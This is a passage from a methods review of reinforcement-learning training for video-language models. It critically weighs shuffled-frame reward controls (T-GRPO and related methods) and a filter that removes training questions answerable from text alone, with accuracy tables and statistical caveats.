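*Video-R1* (2025) uses the shuffled-frame comparison during training. Its variant of GRPO, called T-GRPO, adds a bonus to correct answers if the model does at least as well with ordered frames as with shuffled ones. Du and colleagues point out that GRPO can cancel this bonus. If every correct answer in a group has its reward multiplied by 1 + C, the mean and standard deviation grow by the same factor, so each answer's weight in the update stays the same. In their comparison, though, T-GRPO did slightly better than ordinary GRPO on DyBench (54.5% against 52.4% of pairs), so either the cancellation is incomplete or the difference is noise.

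*Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by subtracting the reward for the model's answer to the shuffled clip, then standardizing the result over many questions at once. A correct answer receives little reward if the model was also right on the shuffled clip. Their method scored 0.3 to 5.2 points higher than GRPO on five sets of questions about first-person videos. On EgoSchema, they used only the 185 questions that VBenchComp labels Temporal or Others, so the 3.1-point gain is about six questions. All the scores come from unshuffled clips. Training already produces answers to shuffled clips, so they could have reported the order gain before and after training with almost no extra work.

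Luan and colleagues apply the control to the training data. They train one copy of a model on ordered clips and another on the same clips and answers with the frames shuffled, then test both on ordered clips. They take the difference between the two as the part of the improvement that depends on order. A third copy, trained on random answers, shows how much of the improvement comes from the training procedure alone. Comparing these copies can trace an improvement to frame order in the training clips, which the eight scores can't do. But the copy trained on shuffled clips may have learned to ignore order, which would exaggerate the difference. Comparing each copy with the untuned model would show whether this happened.

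### Removing questions that text can answer

*Watch Before You Answer* addresses an earlier step, the choice of training questions. Zhang and colleagues examined the Video-R1 training set, which has 116,248 questions about videos and 146,823 about images. They report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without the video, answered 74.5% of the video questions correctly at least once in ten tries.

A random guesser facing four options would be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). The model's figure is lower partly because it tends to repeat the same wrong answer. But not all the questions have four options. *Video-R1* describes most of the data as multiple choice or numerical, and a guesser will seldom hit the right number. If 79% of the video questions had four options and nobody could guess the rest, random guessing would produce the same 74.5%. The figure is therefore almost no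 evidence of how many questions the text gives away. The lower figure for image questions, 33.4%, may also reflect a different mix of formats.

The filter doesn't depend on this test. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer every question once from the text alone, then removed the 30.9% it got right. Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, but one try allows far fewer lucky guesses than ten tries. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on the remaining 181,710 questions. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three benchmarks, including Video-MME.

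| Frames at test | Untuned | Trained on all questions | Trained on filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 53.9 | 58.5 |
| 64 | 57.2 | 53.3 | 59.5 |

Training on the filtered set raised scores by 2.2 to 2.4 points over the untuned model. Scores also rose by 1.6 to 3.2 points on the test questions that GPT-5-mini could not answer from text, so the improvement isn't confined to questions with a known text shortcut.

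The advantage over the full training set is larger, at 4.6 to 6.2 points, but the filter may not be the only cause. The model in the middle column is Video-R1, which went through a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The filtered version appears to start directly from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 16 frames, about two thirds of the gap comes from one benchmark, MMVU. Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised fine-tuning also did badly there, scoring 51.3% against 60.5% for the untuned model. Running the same GRPO training on the unfiltered questions, without the supervised stage, would isolate the effect of the filter.

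Zhang and colleagues also argue that filtered training helps a model use additional frames. Going from 16 to 64 frames added 2.7 points after filtered training and 2.6 points before any training, so the benefit hardly changed. The filter keeps questions that a single frame can answer. The main results don't include a blind, one-frame or shuffled test of the trained model.
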